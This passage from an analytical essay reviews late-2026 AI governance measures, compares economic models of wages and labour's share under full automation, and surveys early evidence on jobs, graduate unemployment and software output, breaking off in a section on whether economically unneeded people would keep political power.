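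Instead, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. The one-page accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). It has no formal means of enforcement (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). On 3 December, more than two months after signing, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

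The United States and China agreed in September to begin a regular dialogue on advanced AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its purpose is to share methods of testing models and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*), but neither measure would stop anyone from building a model.

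In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The agreement limits how AI is used, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government had explained how it would work. The two sides also described it differently. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of major military operations, while China's state news agency spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. The chip limits may slow China's AI, but they are part of the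 race between the two countries and give American companies no reason to delay their own work.

| Step | Effect by early December 2026 | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| July letter and September essay | Called for delay but imposed none | None |
| OpenAI's September pause | Delayed training, then limited internet access during it | 11 days for the pause; no announced end to the limit |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Delayed a release | Less than two months |
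| Anthropic's postponed training | Delayed one model and redirected staff | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Limits the use of new models in research | 14 days per frontier model |
| White House accord | Promised limits, mostly not yet in force | No end date |
| US–China dialogue | Promised shared testing methods and incident warnings | No end date |
| US–China military understanding | Promised a limit on use | No end date |

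Delays this short are compatible with almost any view of inevitability. A longer one would be more informative, because a company loses more ground to rivals the longer it waits. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. If it extends the delay by many months while OpenAI keeps training, it will be much harder to argue that competition leaves a company no choice.

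## What would make human labour lose its value

If companies build AI that can do every job, human wages could rise, fall or disappear. The outcome depends on what is scarce once AI makes labour plentiful, and on what people still want other people to do for them.

Labour can lose its value to three different degrees. Its share of national income may fall close to zero, so nearly all income goes to the owners of machines and other property. Wages may fall below subsistence, so people can find jobs but can't live on the pay. Or there may be no paid work at all, because no employer gains by hiring a person at any wage.

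The labour share can collapse without wages falling, and wages can even rise, as the economist Philip Trammell shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. One of his equations describes machines that can produce everything without help but still make human work more productive. Without its technology terms, it is:

Y = (√K + √L)²

K is capital, including computers and robots, and L is human labour. The wage is then 1 + √(K/L). If L stays at 1, growth in capital has these effects:

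| Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% |

In the last row, people are economically irrelevant, because output would fall by only 2% if they all stopped working, but they earn about fifty times as much as they did at the start.

Whether people whose work is worth little get very low pay or no job at all depends partly on laws and overheads. Suppose an hour of somebody's work is worth $2 to an employer. With a minimum wage of $10, the employer would lose money by hiring her legally. Even without that law, an employer who had to spend $3 an hour on her desk, insurance and supervision would lose money even if she worked for nothing.

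### When machine labour drives down wages

Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, argues that pay could fall too low to live on in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for a research institute that studies trends in AI. He treats AI workers as an enormous addition to the labour supply. His equation leaves the exponents open, but with typical values it becomes:

Y = K^0.3 · (L + A)^0.7

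K here means ordinary capital, such as factories and roads. A is the quantity of AI labour, which can replace human labour L in any job. The wage is:

w = 0.7 · (K / (L + A))^0.3

The wage therefore depends only on the amount of capital per worker, human or artificial. The table shows what happens if AI makes the total supply of labour ten times larger.

| Situation | Output | Wage | Human share of income |
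|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Ten times the labour, same capital | 5 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Ten times the labour and capital | 10 | 1 | 7% |

The wage halves if capital stays fixed and doesn't change if capital grows to keep up. In both cases people's share of income falls by nine-tenths, because machines now do nine-tenths of the work.

Barnett thinks capital might well grow more slowly than labour at first. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a very long time. But even half of today's average wage in a rich country is far above subsistence. If the average wage were ten times subsistence, labour would have to outgrow capital about 2,150-fold to push it down to subsistence. Such a gap seems unlikely to last, because AI workers could also build factories and railways, as Barnett acknowledges. In poor countries,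 where pay is already close to subsistence, a much smaller fall in wages would bring workers down to it.

For the long run he relies on resources that nobody can produce more of, such as land. The income that goes to owners of natural resources is about 5% of the world total, according to Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, so land might have an exponent of 0.05:

Y = K^0.3 · (L + A)^0.65 · W^0.05

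If labour and capital both grow tenfold while the amount of land, W, stays fixed, the wage falls by 11%. Halving the wage would take a millionfold expansion. But the tenfold expansion also raises rents almost ninefold, so a day's pay rents only a tenth as much land as before. Since food takes land to grow, people could become unable to afford it well before their wages had halved, unless farms produced far more per acre.

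Better technology can make up for scarce land. In this example, a 12% rise in productivity cancels the fall in wages from each tenfold expansion. Barnett accepts that innovation may keep wages high for many years after AGI arrives, but argues that it can't do so forever. Growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After progress slows, wages would drift down towards the cost of keeping a worker going. When all workers were human, wages couldn't stay below that cost, because starvation reduced the supply of labour until pay recovered. AI workers may be able to run on less energy than a person needs, so wages could settle at a level too low for people to live on.

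Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. In making these guesses he allows for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers, and he doesn't calculate the figures from the model. He is still fairly optimistic about living standards, because people could live on investments, welfare or charity.

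The figure for 2125 looks high if it rests on the limits of technology. A century of 1% growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7, and Barnett thinks the limits are far away. For the figure to be plausible, either AI would have to speed up research enormously to reach them by then, or something else would have to become scarce much sooner.

### What has to be true for wages to fall

Trammell doesn't think full automation must lower wages. In the simplest case, its effect on wages depends on how well machines substitute for people and on how output changes when labour and capital both double.

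| If labour and capital both double | Machines are good but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Wage may rise or fall | Wage falls |
| Output doubles | Wage rises | Wage may rise or fall |
| Output more than doubles | Wage rises | Wage rises |

Only one of the six combinations guarantees that wages fall. Barnett commented under the post that its conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, and that he found them fairly plausible. Trammell thinks natural resources are too small a part of today's economy to make much difference yet.

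When machines are perfect substitutes for human workers and nothing else is scarce, wages depend on the price of a robot, and cheap robots lower them. Suppose capital has an exponent of 0.3 in the production function and each worker now uses equipment worth $100,000. Investors will divide their money between robots and equipment so that both earn the same return. Under Trammell's formula, every worker, human or robot, then ends up with equipment worth three-sevenths of the price of a robot. If a robot costs $233,000, wages stay the same. If it costs $50,000, they fall by 37%. If it costs $1 million, nobody would build robots until each person had $429,000 worth of equipment, and by then wages would have risen by 55%.

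Wages can also fall because investors stop buying tools for people. Trammell gives an example with two ways to produce goods, one fully automated and one that combines workers with equipment. As the automated method improves, capital moves into it. With the same exponent of 0.3, a tenfold improvement in automated production would cut wages by 63% if workers' tools didn't improve. To keep wages steady, those tools would have to improve about 43% as fast as the automated method, or 4.3% a year if automation improved by 10% a year. This gives some support to Drago's case for AI that assists workers, because such AI could protect wages without improving as fast as the systems that replace people. It would still have to improve much faster than most tools do today.

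### Whether comparative advantage protects wages

Some economists reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties can both gain if each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least, even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system can check 100 contracts or write 200 letters in an hour, while a clerk can check one contract or write ten letters. In the time it takes to write a letter, the AI system could check half a contract but the clerk could check only a tenth of one, so she should write letters. Her ten letters an hour save the AI system three minutes, which is enough to check five contracts. She could have checked only one. Any hourly wage worth between one and five checked contracts therefore leaves both her and the system's owner better off.

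If an AI system can do an hour of a worker's job in three minutes, its owner will never pay her more for that hour than three minutes of AI time would cost. If the system costs $400 an hour to run, she can earn up to $20 an hour, but if it costs $2, she can earn at most ten cents. Trade benefits both sides either way, but she can't live on ten cents an hour.

Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, points out that workers have faced competition from more capable people and from machines before. Over three centuries, population growth and better transport brought tens or hundreds of millions of extra people into each worker's labour market, many of them better than that worker at everything. Low-skilled workers still became much richer. Machines also took over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800, yet by his account labour's share of income has stayed between 50% and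 60% for at least 200 years. He explains this partly by how people spend the money they save when goods get cheaper. When farm machinery lowered the price of food, for example, people spent more on clothes and cars, and the makers of those goods hired more workers.

This is good evidence that automating some tasks, or even most of them, doesn't make labour worthless, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. The extra workers of the past were people who needed food, so they couldn't work for less than a subsistence wage for long. They also took about twenty years to grow up, while a company could add AI workers as fast as it could obtain chips. Readers of Tabarrok's post objected that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not a wage they can live on, and he has since accepted that high wages are not certain.

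### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which had survived several waves of new technology before engines replaced them. A horse could pull about fifty times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, but cheaper transport increased the amount of cargo, so horses stayed in demand. Railways ruined the long-distance coach trade, then created work for horses carrying goods and passengers to and from stations. But tractors, cars and lorries could together do nearly everything a horse did. The number of horses in the United States had fallen by about 70% from its peak by 1950, and by about 85% by 1960. Hay had become much cheaper, but a horse's work still wasn't worth the cost of keeping it.

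Horses always had a comparative advantage in something, yet their work stopped covering their upkeep, so comparative advantage can't guarantee anyone's upkeep. Someone in 1900 could have cited centuries of steady demand for horses, so having survived many partial substitutes is a poor guide to what a general substitute will do.

A collapse in the value of human work would not necessarily reduce the human population, so the comparison with horses is misleading on this point. Horse numbers fell because owners stopped breeding animals they didn't need, whereas people own property, vote and decide for themselves whether to have children.

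Tabarrok gives three other reasons why people may do better than horses. AI is not a perfect substitute for people, since it may be a thousand times better at one task and only twice as good at another. People can also use new technology, as a farmer uses a tractor. Finally, people own the AI systems and will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make.

Under the first reason, people still have something to specialise in, but the clerk's wage can fall to ten cents. The second does distinguish people from horses, though it matters less once AI can drive the tractor. The third seems the most durable, but it protects owners more than workers, because workers benefit only if owners want to buy human work.

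### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies the comparison between a clerk's pay and the cost of AI time to a model of the whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The model includes physical work, so "compute" also covers the energy that machines use.

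He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, is essential to growth. If the economy grows but the amount of bottleneck work doesn't, the price of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality or the arts, can stay at the same level while everything else expands, without becoming ever more expensive.

In Restrepo's model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If people alone did one of these essential jobs, its supply would stay fixed while the supply of everything else grew, so owners of compute would earn more by automating it. People may still do bottleneck work alongside machines, and they alone may do some supplementary work.

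If all work is bottleneck work, output ends up as:

Y = A · (Q + H)

Before AGI, production needs both people and machines, and a shortage of either holds it back. After AGI, their contributions add up, and output is A(Q + H), where Q is the supply of compute, H is the amount of compute it would take to replicate all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Output can then grow as fast as compute does, even if the number of workers never changes.

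The wage follows directly. If replicating an hour of somebody's work takes c units of compute, then her work frees c units for other uses, which produce A · c of output. Her hourly wage is therefore:

w = A · c

People would earn the most by specialising in the work that takes the most compute to replicate. For example, if machines need $20 of compute to do an hour of an accountant's hardest work, she earns $20 an hour. If researchers then found a way to do her job with half the compute, her pay would fall to about $10. But if they halved the compute needed for every job, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and be worth twice as much, so her pay would stay the same.

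Since A settles at a constant level, wages stop growing while output continues to rise with compute. Labour's share of output, H / (Q + H), therefore tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 calculations a second and that one human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. By those estimates, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. With eight billion people, compute would have to double between 23 and 30 times before labour's share fell to 1%. These numbers are very rough because nobody knows how much compute it would take to replicate a person's work.

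The limit on pay also applies to supplementary work. If waiters earned more than it would cost to automate their work, restaurants would automate it, so people keep such jobs only while their labour is cheaper than the compute.

Restrepo still finds that workers as a group would earn more than they did before any automation. He reasons that a representative group of workers could always leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they stay in the wider economy, their work must be worth at least that much there. The argument applies to total wages, so some workers could lose a great deal. A worker whose scarce skill was limiting production would take a sudden pay cut when AI learned the last part of her job.

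Workers who leave would also need land, materials and energy. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode by the economists Seth Benzell and Fradkin, Benzell says that a powerful AI might use up the wood before people could make anything from it. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails for wages if other inputs are scarce, but adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. Wages could still fall, so workers who own no land could be worse off.

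### How far the model can be trusted

Discussants at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper questioned several of its assumptions. In the formal reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even with AGI. If they did, each extra unit of compute would produce less than the last, and wages tied to compute would fall too. Barnett's argument depends on this kind of shortage, so the two models differ mainly in how soon the economy would run out of some resource.

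Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would end up better off than they are today. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy without any, but today's workers already benefit from a great deal of partial automation. When machines have taken over the most expert parts of a job, wages in that job have tended to fall. And if the owners of AI became powerful enough, they might not have to pay workers what their work was worth.

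Their remaining doubt is about the supply of compute. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have helped even more. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. If hardware and algorithms both stopped improving, the cost of machine labour would stop falling, and many jobs that AI could do would remain cheaper for people to do. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already take over, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

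For endless investment to reduce labour's share of income to zero, new machines must also always earn enough to be worth buying. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, calculates that if AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine must earn 33% a year. If machines stopped earning that much, investment would stop, perhaps with 70% or 80% of income going to capital.

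Albrecht is right that a falling labour share need not reach zero. But the hurdle he describes is smaller than it looks, because hardware loses value quickly when newer chips do more calculations for the same money. The same spending buys more compute each year, which is what Restrepo's model requires. In the models of Trammell and Restrepo, human labour keeps some value even if capital can replace it perfectly, because machine labour still costs something. Albrecht says human labour would be worthless in that case.

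### Services that people want from people

Chess grandmasters still earn money even though a phone plays better than they do. Thompson and colleagues similarly argue that people watch athletes because of their struggle. No amount of compute can supply this kind of work, so it lies outside Restrepo's definition of AGI.

Restrepo suspects that many of the jobs people are thought to prefer humans to do are less secure than supposed. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human one. He also doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a much better doctor because it was a machine. His argument is persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but less so for a wedding, a funeral or a football match, where much of the value comes from the people taking part.

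Benzell gives an example from Jewish law, which requires the parents of certain firstborn sons to pay a kohen, a man of priestly descent. No robot can take the job unless religious authorities change the rule. But the payment is five silver shekels however rich the parents are, so it would shrink as a share of income as the economy grew, unless silver became more valuable. For human services to support labour's share of income, people must spend more on them as they get richer.

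Workers as a group could earn more than they do today even if people spent only a small fraction of their income on services that other people provide, as long as total output grew enough. Suppose workers now receive 60% of all income, and that after AGI people spend only 5% of theirs on such services. Workers would then earn more than eight times as much as today if total output had grown a hundredfold, but only a sixth as much if it had doubled.

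Averages could also hide large differences between workers. Sport and music already pay a few stars very well and most others little, and a recording of the best singer can reach everybody. Personal care and teaching would employ more people, because one carer can look after only a few patients. If a small group owned nearly everything, these few customers might pay human chefs and musicians lavishly, but they wouldn't need billions of them.

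Benzell thinks there is more than a 90% chance that labour's share of income will fall a long way within a century of AGI, from about 60% to perhaps 5–20%. He gives less than a 10% chance that it will fall below 1%, and about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher than today. Barnett is much more pessimistic, even allowing for their different starting dates. He guesses that wages will probably be below subsistence by 2125. Both accept that AI could do nearly all work, so much of their disagreement must come from how they expect demand, technology and scarce resources to develop.

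### Who receives the income

When labour's share of income falls, more goes to the owners of other things, mostly machines, companies and land. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel build on his work but think he was wrong about the past, because returns on capital fell and wages rose as capital accumulated. A haulage firm with one driver, for example, gains little from a second lorry. If lorries drove themselves, the second would earn as much as the first, and accumulating capital would no longer lower returns and raise wages.

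Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little value from automation. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

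Small differences in returns would then matter more. If two families each invested $100,000 and reinvested all their returns, after fifty years a family earning 10% a year would have $11.7 million and one earning 7% would have $2.9 million. Today a child of the poorer family could catch up by finding a well-paid job, but in an economy without such jobs she would have to rely on investments or gifts.

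Financially, replacing wages might be easy. If wages are 60% of income now, and output grew tenfold while all wages disappeared, transfers worth 6% of the new output would give everyone as much as they used to earn. If output only doubled, it would take 30%. Individuals could also live on their own capital. Replacing a salary of $50,000 a year would take $1 million at a return of 5%, but only $250,000 at 20%, and Trammell and Patel expect returns to be much higher after full automation. Most people have far less than either sum, so they would need to acquire assets before their wages fell or receive them from the state.

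Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. He thinks work gives people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped, and neither policy would restore that. Under either one, people with no economic leverage might also be unable to make sure that the payments continued.

Trammell and Patel favour a tax on capital that rises with wealth, together with heavy taxes on large inheritances. A tax on land and other natural resources would do less harm to investment, but at present it couldn't raise more than about 5% of income. Albrecht warns that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as they still earned wages. If savers insist on a return of 4% after tax, a 50% tax on returns means machines must earn 8% before tax. Investors would build fewer of them, and workers with fewer machines would produce and earn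 less.

His objection is strongest during the transition, when most people still live on their wages. If wages became negligible, the tax could reduce them very little. It would still slow growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality. They also describe a flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone. This would provide an income without discouraging saving, but it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated.

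Any of these taxes on capital would be hard for one country to impose alone. If a country raised its tax and investors then put all their new money in a rival country with the same amount of capital, the rival would have twice as much capital as the first country in a little under a decade, at a return of 5% a year. At 100% a year, it would take less than a year. Poor countries would struggle most, because they own little capital to tax and have caught up with rich ones mainly by putting cheap labour to better use. They would need transfers from abroad, a hope that Trammell and Patel themselves call utopian.

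## What jobs, wages and firms show so far

The wage models describe an economy in which AI can do every job. Today's AI can't, but it already writes software, answers customers' questions and drafts reports. If it is starting to replace people, the first effects should appear in jobs that consist mostly of these tasks.

Economists call a job exposed to AI if language models could do or speed up many of its tasks. Software developers are highly exposed and electricians hardly at all. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared them using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They counted the full-time staff, between 3.5 and 5 million people, at the same set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

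They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in other jobs:

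1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

The gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and there was no similar pattern among older workers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs and other jobs had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

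### Remote work as a rival explanation

Junior staff need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when everyone works from home. Firms that adopted remote work therefore had a reason to prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI. The rank correlation between suitability for remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both measures rank occupations identically.

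They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they tested AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain the fall in junior hiring. In occupations highly exposed to either one, the junior share of new hires fell by about five percentage points compared with occupations with low exposure. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired a smaller share of juniors.

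The timing also supports them. Junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes, so ChatGPT can't have started it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a gap even after controlling for remote work, and remote work doesn't explain why the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks.

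Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hiring up to 2025, while the payroll study counts young employees up to mid-2026. Remote work could have begun the decline and AI continued it. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work and AI may even work together, because remote work split junior jobs into separate tasks that a computer could handle. If the gap keeps widening while the amount of remote work stays the same, AI will become the more plausible cause.

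### Recent graduates

Recent graduates in the United States had an unemployment rate of 5.7% in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* shows that their position relative to other workers was already worsening before ChatGPT. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people who didn't go to college, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

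Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study unemployment among young graduates in June, July and August 2026. The rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared those months with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points but didn't change the result.

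This is consistent with the payroll study. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a job in a shop isn't working in an exposed occupation, but she isn't unemployed either. A household survey also reaches few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

### Pay and new employers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted by changing how many people they employed and had left base pay largely unchanged. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which also uses the household survey, found that real hourly pay rose by about 3% for workers aged 30 to 49 in more exposed occupations, with no clear change for those under 30. Part of such a rise may not come from raises, because average pay also goes up when a firm stops employing its lowest-paid staff.

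Freelancers' pay can change faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

NPR describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs. At the companies that invested most in AI, entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. But these companies may have been growing already and so had more money to spend on AI. They may also have taken business from rivals that then hired fewer people.

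New firms are harder to see in the data. As computers spread between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of almost one million, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). Payroll statistics record cuts at existing firms promptly but can't record jobs at companies that don't exist yet. Early figures may therefore make a new technology look more destructive than it is.

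Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, found no link between exposure to language models and either kind of job change up to early 2026. Their model suggests why an effect could be too small to notice. A sudden improvement in AI would cut paid hours by 4.6% at once, but the same improvement spread over seven years would cut them by only about a quarter of a percent, and hours would recover after about seven years. They acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

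### How many firms use AI

In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America. Later rounds of the survey show much higher use, but part of the increase comes from the bureau widening its question. The survey also counts firms without measuring how much of their work involves AI, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements counts as much as a bank that has automated its call centre.

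### More code than finished software

AI has changed work most in software, where its effects are unusually easy to measure because developers record each step online. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting every kind of tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

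| Measure of activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks as measures get closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps found hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

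*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Some of that rise reflected company-wide changes. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, the paper estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects, but they probably understate a gain that grows with practice.

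The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and the most eager may have changed their habits at the same time. The extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers probably didn't just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

### The steps that still need people

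At that company, pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that measure misses faults that nobody has noticed.

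Demirer and colleagues estimate how much such steps hold back production. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort that follows it at 0.25, meaning that one is a very poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the equation for one stage of production is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the work arriving from AI, H is human effort and Y is what comes out of the stage. If H stays at 1, more AI has these effects:

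| Work from AI | Output | Value of an extra hour of human effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2.5 |

Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because people still have to check it, decide what to release and persuade customers to use it. Meanwhile, an hour of their work becomes much more valuable. A company that wants more output at this point should hire reviewers or find a way to do without them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a company, StrongDM, that does without them and forbids people to review the code its agents write. If AI can review code as well as a person, the equation no longer applies and a reviewer can charge no more than the machine costs.

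### What stable employment can tell us

Even if AI will eventually make labour worthless, wages need not fall steadily along the way. As long as production depends on some human step, the people who do it may earn more. In Restrepo's model, a worker's pay drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last part of her job. We should therefore expect stable employment before full automation, just as we should if AI remains a tool that people use.

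Suppose somebody thinks full automation is as likely as not to come eventually. She gives stable employment in 2026 a 90% chance if it is coming and a 95% chance if it isn't. Seeing stable employment should then lower her confidence in full automation only from 50% to about 49%. She learns little more from the gap among young workers, since ordinary technologies also displace some groups of workers.

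Stable employment counts against forecasts of rapid job losses. Fairlie and Wu note that Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and that Altman has said he expected more displacement by now. Anyone who expected mass unemployment by 2026 was wrong about the timing, even if it happens later.

### Signs that would separate the two futures

Better evidence would come from measures that should move in different directions depending on whether AI assists people or replaces them.

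| Measure | If AI mainly assists people | If AI is replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in exposed jobs | Hiring of young people recovers | The decline spreads to experienced workers |
| Pay for checking AI's work | Stays high while checkers are scarce | Falls as AI takes over the checking |
| New companies | Hire more people as they grow | Reach large sales with very few staff |
| Human hours | Rise somewhere as output grows | Fall while output grows faster |
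| Labour share | Roughly stable | Falls while output growth accelerates |

The last of these is the most informative, but only if both parts happen together. If output grows by 2% in a year and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 59%, total pay rises by only 0.3%. Weak unions or less competition between employers could cause that without AI. If output grows by 10% and the share falls by the same amount, total pay rises by about 8%. Workers are better off, but more of the growth comes from something other than their work. If this continued for a few years, with the share falling faster each year, it would be hard to explain unless machines were replacing people on a large scale.

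The AI industry's own expansion could produce the same pattern even if its customers had replaced no workers. Building data centres adds to output, and chipmakers earn large profits with relatively few employees, so a construction boom could raise growth and lower the labour share. Economists would need to find the pattern in industries that use AI, such as banking, insurance and retail, before treating it as a sign that human labour was losing its value.

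## Whether people without economic value would keep political power

People whose work had no economic value would still be citizens, and in a democracy they could still vote. The argument that they would lose their influence anyway has four premises.

1. Rulers heed ordinary people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and willing officials.
2. AI could take over each of these roles.
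3. Rulers who don't need people will gradually stop heeding them.
4. Legal rights can't prevent this, because a right is worth little unless somebody enforces it.

Kulveit and colleagues defend all four. David Duvenaud, a co-author, goes further in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states competing with one another needed educated, free citizens.

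The second premise follows almost directly from the definition of AGI, since what soldiers and tax inspectors do is also work. But governments might replace them at very different times. If AI could do office work long before it could control crowds in the street, soldiers would gain bargaining power for a while as everyone else lost it.

The word "partly" in the first premise allows for other motives. Rulers may also listen to people because they fear a revolt or an election defeat, or because they think it is right. If those motives are strong enough on their own, the third premise can be false even if the first is true.

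### Armies, taxes and the vote

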